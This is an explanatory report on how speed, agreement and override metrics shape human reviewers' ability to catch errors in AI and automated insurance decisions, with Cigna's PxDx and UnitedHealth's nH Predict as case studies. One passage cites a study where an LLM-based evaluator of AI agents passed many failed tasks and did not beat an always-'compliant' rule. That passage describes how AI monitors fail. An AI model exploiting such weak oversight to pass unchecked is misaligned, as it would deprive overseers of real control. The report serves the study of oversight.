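# How speed, agreement and override metrics affect whether human reviewers catch AI errors

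## What the metrics record and whom they could remove

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person checks what an automated system produces and has the power to change it. For example, a doctor at an insurance company signs or refuses a denial that software recommended, and an engineer approves or sends back code that a program wrote. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) write in *Secure Human Oversight of AI* that oversight staff should spot inaccurate outputs, malfunctions and threats to fundamental rights, and act to limit the harm. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems.

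Managers commonly evaluate reviewers by how fast they work, how often they agree with some reference, and how seldom they overrule the system. None of these metrics measures how many errors a reviewer finds. An organisation that uses them could therefore silence or lose the reviewers who find the most errors, even though it hired them to do so.

### What each number counts

An *override* is a reviewer's decision to reject or change a recommendation from the system or an earlier reviewer. Scorecards usually record speed as *handle time*, the time a reviewer spends on one case or the time the employer allots to it. The *agreement rate* is the share of cases in which a reviewer's decision matches a reference, which may be the system, an auditor or the majority of other reviewers. When the reference is the system, 96% agreement means the reviewer overrode it in 4% of cases. A reviewer who often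 overrides the system can still have a high agreement rate with an auditor if the auditor supports those overrides.

Other terms describe whether the checking works. The *catch rate* is the share of errors reaching a reviewer that the reviewer finds. A *false override* is an override of a correct recommendation. *Error prevalence* is the share of recommendations reaching the reviewer that are wrong. Measuring any of these requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and in ordinary work often nobody knows. A manager can get around this with a *planted error*, a case with a known error added to the ordinary queue to test whether the reviewer finds it.

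*Rubber-stamping* means approving recommendations without examining them closely enough to find an error. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the broader term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep up the appearance of control while reviewers lack the time, authority or incentive to exercise it.

### Why managers use them

The case for watching speed rests on an inequality from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences. Let V be the number of outputs that need review in a period, L the time one proper review takes, and C the reviewer time available. Reviewers can review everything properly only if V × L ≤ C. If 1,000 cases arrive in a week and each needs six minutes, the organisation needs 100 hours of reviewer time. With only 50 hours, it must leave half the cases unread or give each one three minutes,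 and either way the chance of catching an error falls. The shortage can last, because AI-assisted output can grow faster than an organisation can hire and train reviewers. A manager who presses slow reviewers may therefore be protecting the cases at the back of the queue and the people waiting on them.

Agreement between reviewers is an attractive metric when nobody can be certain of the right answer. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics checked 40 data analyses written by AI agents for major methodological errors, with three reviewers per analysis. Their pairwise agreement was 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If trained statisticians differ that much over what counts as a major error, a manager cannot simply count errors caught. The manager can still check whether reviewers treat similar cases the same way,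 which matters in itself to a claimant whose neighbour got a different answer on the same facts.

If supervisors instead reward people based on their impression of who is good, they can favour their friends, which they cannot easily do with a case count. Prendergast and Topel (1993) modelled this problem in *Favoritism in Organizations* and concluded that firms will typically use bureaucratic rules to hand out rewards, even though such rules are known to be inefficient after the fact.

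For low override frequency the best defence is a piece of probability. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, splits a checker's performance into *sensitivity*, meaning how well the person tells wrong outputs from right ones, and *criterion*, meaning how much evidence the person wants before acting. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats the monitoring of AI systems as a task of this kind. The best criterion depends on error prevalence and on costs. If p is the error prevalence, and a correct decision of either kind costs nothing, a reviewer should override only when the evidence is at least

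(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false override ÷ cost of a missed error)

times as likely to turn up with a wrong output as with a right one. Where 20 outputs in 1,000 are wrong and both mistakes cost the same, that number is 49. Most hunches fall well short of it. Someone who overrules a very accurate system on hunches is probably making its decisions worse, and a manager is right to ask why.

### A thousand cases

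An invented example shows how two different reviewers would score on the metrics. A system decides 1,000 cases and gets 20 wrong. A careful reviewer catches 70% of the errors and wrongly overrides 2% of the correct outputs, while a quick one catches 10% and wrongly overrides 0.2%.

| | Careful reviewer | Quick reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, of 20 | 14 | 2 |
| Errors missed | 6 | 18 |
| False overrides, of 980 correct outputs | 19.6 | 2.0 |
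| All overrides | 33.6 | 4.0 |
| Agreement with the system | 96.6% | 99.6% |
| Decisions that are right (plain accuracy) | 97.4% | 98.0% |
| Share of overrides that are right | about 42% | about 50% |

The quick reviewer scores better on agreement and override frequency, as expected, but also on accuracy and the share of overrides that are correct, two measures a careful manager might add as a safeguard. Someone who approved all 1,000 cases without reading them would also be right 98.0% of the time, so at this error prevalence, accuracy does not distinguish the quick reviewer from someone who reviews nothing.

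Which reviewer an organisation should prefer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The careful reviewer prevents 12 more errors than the quick one but makes 17.6 more false overrides, so the careful reviewer is better if a missed error does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a false override (17.6 divided by 12). If a false override means that a colleague spends ten minutes on a second look, and a missed error means that a patient goes without treatment, the ratio is far above 1.5. Where an override does its own damage, such as holding up a payment somebody needs, the ratio could be below 1.5, and the quick reviewer would then be better.

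Catch rate alone cannot show whether the careful reviewer is better at spotting errors or just more suspicious, since a reviewer who overrode everything would score 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies signal detection to people checking AI-assisted work, makes this objection to tests that score only hits and recommends scoring false alarms too. Its sensitivity formula converts the catch rate and the false-override rate to standard normal scores and subtracts the second from the first. The careful reviewer scores about 2.6 and the quick one about 1.6. The careful reviewer therefore overrides on less evidence, but is also better at telling wrong outputs from right ones.

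The accuracy ranking also depends on the AI system. If the same two people review a worse system, which errs in 100 of 1,000 cases, the careful reviewer is right 95.2% of the time and the quick one 90.8%. The two are equally accurate when the AI errs in about 2.9% of cases. Below that rate, each improvement in the AI makes the careful reviewer look worse compared with the quick one, even though neither has changed, and increases the reviewing time spent per error caught. The quick reviewer agrees with the system more often in both settings.

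The table leaves out time. Suppose the careful reviewer takes six minutes a case, the quick one takes one minute, and each has 50 hours available. The quick reviewer finishes all 1,000 cases in about 17 hours and catches 2 errors. The careful reviewer finishes 500, leaves the rest to the system, and catches 7. The quick reviewer would catch more errors per hour only if the careful one took over seven times as long on each case. A very slow reviewer can therefore do less good than a hasty one, but a handle-time target doesn't show whether a particular reviewer catches enough extra errors to make up for the extra time.

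Automated evaluators have shown something close to the empty-chair problem. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared four of them with human judgements of how AI agents had performed on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. A rule that always answered "compliant" would have matched the human labels for policy compliance in an estimated 69% of episodes, and none of the four evaluators beat it. The evaluator built on a language model had a false-pass rate of 39.9% and a false-fail rate of 1.8% when judging whether tasks were done correctly. A manager who scores human reviewers by agreement faces the same problem when most cases are fine, because a reviewer who approves everything will still score well.

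There is little evidence that people who rarely override do so only when they are sure, and it too comes from models. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) tested how many helper answers should have to agree before they overturn an AI system's majority answer. Stricter requirements reduced the number of overrides but did not consistently raise the share that corrected a mistake. When the helpers were more accurate than the base model, that share fell from 84% to 54% as the requirement rose from seven agreeing answers to all eight. The unanimous overrides came from only five questions, so the drop may be due to chance.

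An override count also combines changes to a decision with changes to its explanation. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording work that people share with AI agents, reviewers tag each override with a reason and mark whether they kept the underlying decision. In one example, a reviewer rewrites the explanation of an insurance decision but leaves the decision alone. If many reviewers do this around one policy clause, the system is probably deciding correctly but explaining badly. If they keep reversing the decision, the system is getting it wrong. The organisation can use either pattern to see what to fix in the system, whereas a plain count treats every override as a mark against the reviewer.

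*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) treats a drop in review time while approvals hold steady as a sign that reviewers may be paying less attention. It reads a falling rate of disagreement with the system the same way, whereas most scorecards would count both as improvements. The paper also warns that employers can reuse these figures to evaluate staff, which makes them subject to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. It calls on employers to remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. A reviewer with 99.6% agreement and very short handle times could be approving outputs without checking them, or could be a competent person reviewing an excellent system, and it is impossible to tell which from those two figures.

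### Changing how people work and changing who works

Evaluating reviewers on these metrics can reduce the number of errors caught in two ways. The *incentive effect* is the change a metric causes in how the same people work, as when a careful reviewer stays but learns to let doubtful cases pass. The *sorting effect* is the change in who is hired, promoted or dismissed, and who chooses to leave. The difference matters because dropping the metric may restore the old habits but will not bring back the people who left.

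The best-known measurement of both effects is in *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000), which studied Safelite Glass Corporation, an American company that moved its windscreen installers from hourly wages to pay per windscreen. Output per worker rose by 44%. Most of the installers worked under both schemes, so Lazear could compare each person's output before and after the change. The working-paper version, Lazear (1996), reports logarithmic coefficients of 0.36 for the overall gain and 0.20 for a given worker's gain, or about 43% and 22% as ordinary percentages. On the logarithmic scale, the incentive effect accounts for roughly five-ninths of the gain, and sorting for much of the rest. Lazear and Shaw (2007), in *Personnel Economics*, later put the split at about half and half.

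Lazear also found that, after the switch, departures fell among productive installers relative to slow ones. Among roughly the fastest tenth, each extra windscreen installed per day was associated with a further drop of about 1.4 percentage points in monthly turnover, more than a third of the usual rate. Sick leave is the clearest example of sorting in the data. Individual workers took about as much sick leave under the new scheme as under the old, but paid sick hours fell by almost 60% because the people who took the most had left.

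Safelite could pay for volume with less risk to quality, though, because a badly fitted windscreen tends to break soon and the company knows who fitted it. The installer had to redo the job unpaid and buy the replacement glass. An error that a reviewer misses may come to light years later or never, with no record of who missed it.

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out what happens when an employer can measure one part of a job but not another. To apply their model to reviewing, let t₁ be the attention a reviewer gives to closing cases and t₂ the attention given to looking for errors. The employer sees only noisy measurements of these, x₁ and x₂, and pays a wage of β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂, where β is fixed pay and the αs are rates of pay for measured results. In the version behind their main results, the burden of effort on the reviewer depends only on the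 total, t₁ + t₂, so the reviewer directs attention to wherever the next unit of it earns most. If the employer can count cases closed but not errors caught, α₂ is zero, and any positive α₁ draws attention from looking for errors to closing cases.

Paying reviewers on a rough measure of errors caught does not fully solve this problem. Workers dislike income that varies with luck, and in the model the resulting combined loss to worker and employer grows with the noise in the measure and with the square of the pay rate attached to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore conclude that the harder it is to measure one duty, the less an employer should tie pay to results on any other duty that competes for the same attention. Under some conditions, a flat wage is the best contract even when output can be measured well.

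That result holds only if people do a reasonable amount of work without extra pay. A salaried reviewer who reads nothing is no better than a hurried one, and Ditz and colleagues warn that poor working conditions can reduce the motivation a flat wage relies on. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest grouping the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, and using strong incentives only in the first. For an organisation that checks AI output, that would mean timing the people who process routine cases but not timing those who look for errors.

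Even a reviewer who looks hard and finds an error might keep quiet about it. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows how keeping quiet can be in an employee's interest. The blog Overcoming Bias summarizes the model in *Why Yes Men*. A boss wants to know some quantity X. An employee can estimate it, and working harder makes the estimate better. The boss has a rougher estimate and wants to encourage the work. If nobody will ever learn more about X than these two estimates, the boss can judge the employee only by how close the employee's answer comes to the boss's own estimate.

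This works tolerably well while the employee has no idea what the boss thinks, because the best guess at the boss's estimate is then the best guess at X, and careful work brings the employee closer to both. Once the employee has some idea of the boss's view, the best-paid answer shifts towards that view and away from what the employee found. Prendergast concludes that firms may do better to give up incentive pay altogether to keep their workers honest.

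A reviewer scored on agreement with an AI system can get a perfect score by copying the recommendation on the screen, without assessing the case. Agreement with an auditor who decides separately, and whose decision the reviewer cannot see, is a much better measure because matching it takes some effort. Even then, a reviewer can score well by learning the auditor's habits, including the auditor's mistakes.

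### What would show that good reviewers leave

Holmstrom, Milgrom and Prendergast describe how a score changes behaviour. Whether such scores also remove the best error-finders is an empirical question. The careful reviewer in the example is slow by assumption, but if real reviewers who know their field well are both quicker and more accurate than their colleagues, a speed target will tend to keep them, much as Safelite kept its best installers.

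To show that a metric selects against good reviewers, a researcher would have to link exits, dismissals or promotions to individual catch rates. The researcher could follow Lazear's analysis of departures, measuring errors caught instead of windscreens fitted. Selection would mean that reviewers with high catch rates leave or lose their jobs more often, relative to their colleagues, where the metric applies than where it does not. This comparison is needed because good reviewers may get better job offers even without the metric. The researcher should also hold false overrides constant, because reviewers who catch many errors might also reject many correct outputs and be dismissed for that. High turnover after a new quota would not be enough evidence, even if resignation letters blamed the quota. A fall in the team's catch rate would not be enough either, because the incentive effect alone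 could cause it.

Such data are hard to collect. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 errors has an observed catch rate of 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 48% to 85%. If 2% of cases contain errors, a reviewer has to go through 1,000 cases to encounter 20, and someone has to identify those errors independently.

The closest existing evidence comes from stock analysts, who forecast company earnings, and does not involve AI. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that, after controlling for accuracy, inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over bold forecasts (those far from the consensus). Inexperienced analysts also strayed less from the consensus, as one would expect if they understood the risk. *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*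 (Clement and Tse, 2005) found that bold forecasts were more accurate than those that stayed with the herd. Together, the studies suggest that the industry punished some of its newer analysts for making the most informative kind of forecast.

Accuracy still affected analysts' careers. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed roughly 12,000 analysts between 1983 and 2000. Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up to a more prestigious brokerage, and extremely inaccurate ones were about 62% more likely to move down. With accuracy held constant, analysts who were often more optimistic than the consensus were 90% more likely to move up, and accuracy mattered less when an analyst covered shares the brokerage was underwriting. Brokerages could reward accuracy because every forecast could eventually be checked against published earnings. When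 a reviewer wrongly lets the system deny a claim, there may never be a comparable check unless the claimant appeals.

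## Health insurers: doctors scored on speed, case managers held to an algorithm

Few patients appeal when a health insurer refuses to pay. Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, expected only 5% of people to contest a denial from one of its automated systems, according to internal documents that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described in 2023. The doctor who signs a denial is therefore often the last person able to notice that it is wrong. Former staff say that Cigna scored its doctors on speed and that UnitedHealth Group scored its case managers on agreement with an algorithm's forecast.

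### Debby Day and the Cigna dashboard

Debby Day worked at Cigna from 2005 to 2022 as a medical director, a doctor who approves or denies requests to pay for treatment. Cigna's nurses could approve requests themselves, but they sent doctors the ones they wanted to deny or were unsure about, because many states require a doctor to make the final decision on a denial. Day was therefore reviewing nurses' work rather than AI output, and an override usually meant approving a request that a nurse had recommended denying. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, Rucker and Armstrong (2024) reconstructed her last years there from interviews, emails, a recorded call and two of Cigna's monthly spreadsheets.

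The spreadsheet, which one of Day's managers called the "productivity dashboard", went to more than 70 medical directors and let them compare their output. It gave a handle time for each kind of case, including four minutes for a prior authorisation (a request for approval before treatment), four and a half for a hospital discharge decision, and between two and five for most drug requests. Cigna said these were the average times its doctors took, but Day and others understood them as maximums.

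The dashboard also gave each doctor a percentage score. Cigna would not say how it calculated the score, so Rucker and Armstrong inferred a formula. They multiplied the number of cases of each type a doctor handled by the minutes allotted to that type, then divided the total by the hours the doctor worked that month. This reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors, and all but one of the rest came within one or two percentage points. Cigna replied that the reporters' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate and that the formula might be too, but would not say what was wrong with either. The formula is probably close to the one Cigna used, since it fits nearly every doctor on the list.

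In an eight-hour day made up entirely of prior authorisations, a doctor would have to decide 120 cases to score 100%. A score of 70%, which Cigna later demanded of Day, means 84 cases, or one every 5 minutes and 43 seconds. A doctor who spends eight minutes on each case decides 60 and scores 50%, regardless of whether the decisions are right.

A few difficult files can quickly lower a doctor's score. Suppose a doctor spends four minutes on each routine request but half an hour on any file that looks wrong. Each of those files takes as long as seven and a half routine ones but counts as one. The doctor scores about 73% on a day with five of them and about 68% on a day with six.

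Cigna denied that the number measured speed, saying it compared the time doctors spent on medical judgement with the time they spent on other work, such as meetings and training. The reporters' formula is partly consistent with that. For a doctor who handles one kind of case, the score equals the share of working hours spent on cases, multiplied by the ratio of allotted time to actual time per case. A doctor could score 70% by working at exactly the allotted pace but spending 30% of the month in meetings, or by attending no meetings and taking 43% longer than allotted. A manager couldn't distinguish the two from the score alone. Day said her managers told her to raise her score by reviewing more cases in her normal hours.

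Day took longer than many colleagues because she read the patients' records and looked up guidelines and studies. She said the files contained more mistakes after Cigna moved much of the nursing work to the Philippines. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient when the request was for her newborn's epilepsy evaluation. Day believed this mistake would certainly have led to a denial. In another, a nurse recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck, but the injury was to a hip and the patient needed the scan. Day also handled an appeal in which Cigna had refused a test for a patient who supposedly had a sexually transmitted disease but actually had toenail fungus.

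Three remembered cases don't establish a catch rate, and nobody has published how often Day wrongly overrode a nurse or how many errors her faster colleagues found. Another medical director complained by email that the overseas nurses' reports were "messes", which supports her account of the files. There is also some evidence that she wasn't just lenient. Years earlier, she had noticed doctors prescribing an expensive immune treatment where it made no medical sense, and wrote a policy to restrict it. She said the policy saved Cigna millions of dollars and earned her bonuses and stock options. She also asked how often appeals overturned the medical directors' decisions, which would have partly measured their quality, but nobody would tell her.

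In February 2019 Day questioned the metrics in emails to her managers. Her boss replied that transaction volume was a factor in merit raises, bonuses and stock awards. By October 2020 Cigna had put her on a performance improvement plan that required a score of at least 70%, and had warned her that she could lose her job if she failed. The 70% target was slightly below the median for medical directors, so a large minority of her colleagues would also have missed it. Day refused to change how she reviewed cases and appealed to HR. An HR employee wrote that her supervisor appreciated her attention to detail but had metrics "that he must hold everyone to".

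Cigna never dismissed her. She became depressed, worked part time for some months in 2021, and retired in late spring 2022. Her departure is consistent with the metric having a sorting effect, but one resignation cannot show that careful doctors left more often than others. A second former medical director, whom the reporters found independently of Day, described the incentive effect. This doctor said that when there was too much work, you sometimes had to accept the nurse's recommendation and "click and close", the staff's phrase for pasting in the prepared denial and moving on.

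Cigna disputed most of this. It called Day a disgruntled former employee, said it forbids doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation, and said it had never heard of "click and close". It also denied that doctors' pay depended on denials or handle times, which is hard to reconcile with the 2019 email. Cigna first said it did not use the dashboard to evaluate medical directors, but later said managers might use the figure as "one data point" when a doctor was a significant outlier. Day's performance plan fits the second statement much better than the first.

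The score credits approvals and denials equally, so it rewards whichever takes less time. Cigna's best argument is that approving is quicker, so a doctor in a hurry would approve claims. A denial can require a deeper look at the clinical data, a letter, a senior colleague's opinion and a call to the treating doctor. If Cigna is right, time pressure would produce too many approvals, and whoever funds the health plan would pay for them. Day and the other doctor said denying was faster because the nurse had already written the justification. Both accounts may be true of different cases, since doctors sometimes have to write the justification themselves. Review times split by outcome would show which was faster overall, but neither Cigna nor the reporters gave any.

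An insurer could replace the nurses with an AI system that drafts denials and keep this score. The doctor would still have four minutes and ready-made text. Catching an error might then matter more, because software can repeat a mistake across thousands of files.

### PxDx: denials in batches

Cigna already used software in this way for some cheaper claims. PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checks bills after treatment. It checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the test or procedure necessary. If it is, Cigna pays. If not, a medical director signs the denial. ProPublica's documents showed that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials. Cigna's monthly scorecards counted these cases too, and one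 doctor handled 121,000 in two months.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At one minute each, they would take 5,000 hours. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, said that reviewing each rejection by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors. Processing a denial the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying small claims had been cheaper than denying them.

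In a published rebuttal, Cigna described PxDx as simple sorting technology that matches codes without algorithms or artificial intelligence. The company said that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that 94% of the claims it processes are paid automatically, and that its denials make up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims. A doctor can resubmit a bill with a corrected code, and a provider in Cigna's network should not charge the patient for a denied service. Cigna sends a physician no more than 50 claims at a time, according to *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* in Becker's Payer Issues.

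The two sets of figures are compatible. If the 300,000 denials were the 6% that Cigna did not pay automatically, about 5 million claims went through PxDx in those two months. The limit of 50 also matches the former doctor's description. The accounts differ on what the doctors did. Cigna says medical directors review the mismatched claims, but Muney said no doctor or nurse reviews them, and former employees said the doctors saw no patient records. If the former employees are right, even the most careful doctor could not have caught an error that was not visible in the codes.

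ProPublica followed the case of Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose $350 vitamin D test confirmed a deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for the test, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the records and found the test necessary. The case shows that the process could produce a wrong denial and that a second review inside the company did not correct it. It doesn't show how many of the other 300,000 denials were wrong, and a count of reversals wouldn't either if only one patient in twenty appeals.

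Cigna members sued over PxDx in California in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd later ruled that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, InsuranceNewsNet reported in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In April 2026 Drozd's *Minute Order* (2026) gave the remaining plaintiffs until 15 October to ask for a class action. In August the two sides requested more time in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

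### nH Predict and the 1% target

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages patients' care after they leave hospital. It works for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to Medicare, the American government's insurance for older and disabled people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, matches each patient with similar people among 6 million past patients, using details such as diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. It uses these matches to predict how long the patient will stay in a nursing home and when they will be ready to leave. Case managers, who are licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, follow each patient's progress. If they think the patient no longer qualifies for a paid stay, or are unsure, they refer the case to a naviHealth physician, and only a physician can deny further payment.

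Ross and Herman (2023) obtained internal documents for a series of articles in the health news outlet STAT. The documents show that in 2022 naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the days nH Predict had forecast, then narrowed it to less than 1% for 2023. The company added up the days across each case manager's patients, so if the algorithm forecast a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay a total of 101. The target works like an agreement rate that counts disagreement in only one direction, because case managers miss it when patients stay longer than predicted but not when they leave early.

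Adding up the days lets a case manager offset one long stay with several shorter ones, but a 1% margin is small. LeadingAge, which represents nursing homes, told Senate investigators about a patient whose predicted stay was 13.2 days and who was prescribed 16 more days of intravenous medicine after that. To fit 16 extra days into a 1% margin, a case manager would need about 1,600 predicted days, or 94 patients with predicted stays of 17 days who all left exactly on time. A 3% margin would take about 31 such patients. Ross and Herman interviewed one case manager who had 27 patients at once and had recently had 40.

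Luck would also have strongly affected which case managers met the target. Suppose nH Predict's forecasts are right on average and typically 17 days, and the time patients need varies around the forecast with a standard deviation of eight days (an assumed figure). The total for 100 patients would then have a standard deviation of about 4.7%. A case manager who discharged every patient on exactly the right day would still miss the 1% target about 42% of the time and the 3% target about 26% of the time.

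The change from 3% to 1% may have been less severe than it looks. The 2023 document said the figure included "short stays", in which patients soon go back to hospital or choose to recover at home. The 2022 document did not mention them. If naviHealth had previously left them out, including them would have made the target easier to meet, because a patient who returned to hospital after three days of a predicted 17 would put the case manager 14 days under the prediction.

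There were good reasons to monitor how long patients stayed in nursing homes. For decades, the homes had made money by keeping patients as long as they could, and most patients would rather be at home, where their risk of infection is lower. Several former employees told Ross and Herman that nH Predict helped them understand what a patient was likely to need. They complained that managers turned the predicted discharge date into a deadline after UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020.

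### The staff who asked for more days

Former employees said that managers pushed back when staff tried to extend a stay past the predicted date, and asked whether those who did so repeatedly needed retraining. In 2021 staff in at least two states complained in internal messages that naviHealth's physicians were ending payment for patients the staff had clearly marked as not ready to leave. Two of those patients still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare classes as skilled care. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told Ross and Herman that the company did not know of these complaints and that it trains its physicians to read every document.

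These messages are better evidence than the later interviews because employees wrote them at the time, about particular patients, without a reporter asking. They suggest that frontline staff found errors and that physicians overruled them, but they give only one side of the cases. Casey Schwarz, a lawyer at the Medicare Rights Center, cautioned that without knowing all the details, it was hard to say whether the denials broke Medicare's rules.

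Supervisors also tracked appeals. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said her supervisor told her that her appeals were high and asked whether she was finding out why patients appealed. A naviHealth spokesperson said the company asks about reasons to improve its services. A successful appeal is one of the few outside signs that a denial was wrong, but a simple count of appeals doesn't show how many succeeded. According to federal records, insurers or independent reviewers eventually reverse most denials of skilled nursing care.

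Lynch, an occupational therapist, is the only former case manager Ross and Herman name. She said naviHealth dismissed her in the spring of 2023 for missing several goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing paperwork late. The company had first put her on a performance plan. She blamed her daily patient load for the late paperwork and said that meeting the numbers would have meant disregarding what patients needed. It is unclear from this whether she would have kept her job if she had met the length-of-stay target but still filed paperwork late.

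It is also unclear how often Lynch was right to want more time. In one case, a 78-year-old man recovering from knee surgery could not manage the stairs in his home. Lynch's manager told her to ask the nursing home whether it had taught him to "butt bump" up and down them. The director of rehabilitation thought this unsafe. But Lynch said that Medicare's rules didn't seem to support a longer stay. An extension might therefore have been a false override under the rules she had to apply, even if the patient had good reason to want one.

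UnitedHealth said naviHealth neither uses the tool to deny care nor gives staff incentives to deny it. A spokesperson said the 1% target drew on company-wide data and was one of several measures, and that supervisors would look into why a case manager missed it and would not judge anyone on it alone. The documents do include other measures, including how many patients staff managed and how many they met in person. But they also list the target among a case manager's own performance goals and compare staff against it month by month. One presentation shows a group that met the target early in 2023 but was missing it by the summer. Missing it evidently did not lead to automatic dismissal. The claim that staff risked losing their jobs over it comes from former employees, three of whom spoke to Ross and Herman for the article on the target.

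Besides holding case managers to the target, naviHealth limited which requests they could approve. Until November 2023, it barred frontline staff from approving rehabilitation for most people who lived permanently in nursing homes. Staff had to send those requests to physicians, who they said usually refused. The company then dropped the restriction, saying an internal review had found that frontline staff could handle more of these cases. One employee recalled colleagues' surprise at "just giving us freedom to approve stuff".

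### What the law requires of a reviewer

American rules on insurance reviews mostly concern who decides and how. California requires insurers to conduct a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims. Maryland's law on employers' group plans requires an insurer's doctors to be objective and flexible in each case. The state's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a doctor who rubber-stamped software output would find it hard to comply. In *Fox v. Bowen* in 1987, a federal judge ruled that coverage decisions for Medicare patients in nursing homes need an individual assessment and cannot follow blanket rules that the law does not support. Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's circumstances. Medicare's regulator told Ross and Herman that an algorithm's predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending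 payment.

A four-minute handle time or a 1% target does not obviously break any of these rules. A regulator would have to show, using the insurer's internal records, that the target stopped reviewers from giving cases the attention the law requires. HealthLeaders reported that Timothy Hauser, a senior US Labor Department official, said the agency was investigating how insurers use and supervise the doctors who review mental health claims. Particular states may separately restrict how insurers pay or time their reviewers.

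### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Families of patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the companies used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two contract claims he let continue depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions.

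The plaintiffs asked for records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its staff. UnitedHealth Group opposed the request in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The company said that about 2,000 care coordinators, the filing's name for case managers, can approve coverage but cannot deny it. It said that roughly 122 medical directors decide on denials by applying Medicare's criteria, without relying on nH Predict. UnitedHealth argued that the coordinators' metrics were therefore irrelevant. It also cited an earlier case against the railway BNSF, in which the plaintiff wanted personnel records to show that bad reviews pushed employees into misconduct to improve their numbers. The court called that reasoning "too remote and speculative".

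According to UnitedHealth's filing, coordinators decide whether to approve a longer stay or refer the patient to a physician, and they use nH Predict to help set the dates of these reviews. If a target makes coordinators refer more patients, or refer them sooner, it can increase denials even if no physician ever looks at the algorithm's forecast.

On 9 March 2026 the magistrate judge, Shannon Elkins, ordered UnitedHealth to hand over much of this material. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) covers evaluation, pay and discipline records from November 2017 onward for coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on post-acute care (care after a hospital stay). The records start about 20 months before naviHealth began working for UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, so the plaintiffs can compare incentives before and after. Elkins refused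 a broader request for the disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees.

According to the same order, which cites a Senate investigation, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Blumenthal (2025), the senator who wrote to UnitedHealthcare about the investigation, said it drew on more than 280,000 pages from three insurers. In another letter, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) said insurers refused admission to skilled nursing facilities, rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals far more often than they refused other treatments. These figures are weak evidence about the length-of-stay target because they concern whether patients can enter a facility, whereas the target concerns how long they stay. UnitedHealth also told the court that it does not use nH Predict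 for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals. A rising denial rate also does not show how many of the denials were wrong.

UnitedHealth won an extension until 29 April to produce the documents (Hilton, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, 2026) and another short one in May (Elkins, *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time*, 2026). The company's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, again denies the central allegations. No court has ruled on whether nH Predict replaced doctors' judgement. In May, Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek class certification and scheduled the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because on 1 September Elkins postponed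 an earlier deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and told both sides to propose new dates for the remaining deadlines (*Minute Entry*, 2026).

The personnel records could help show whether naviHealth lost the case managers who were best at spotting premature discharges, provided someone also judged independently which extension requests were justified. But UnitedHealth told the court that it keeps the records in at least three databases and that they don't contain managers' notes, so they may not include the reason for a dismissal.

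## Patent examiners and software reviewers under output targets

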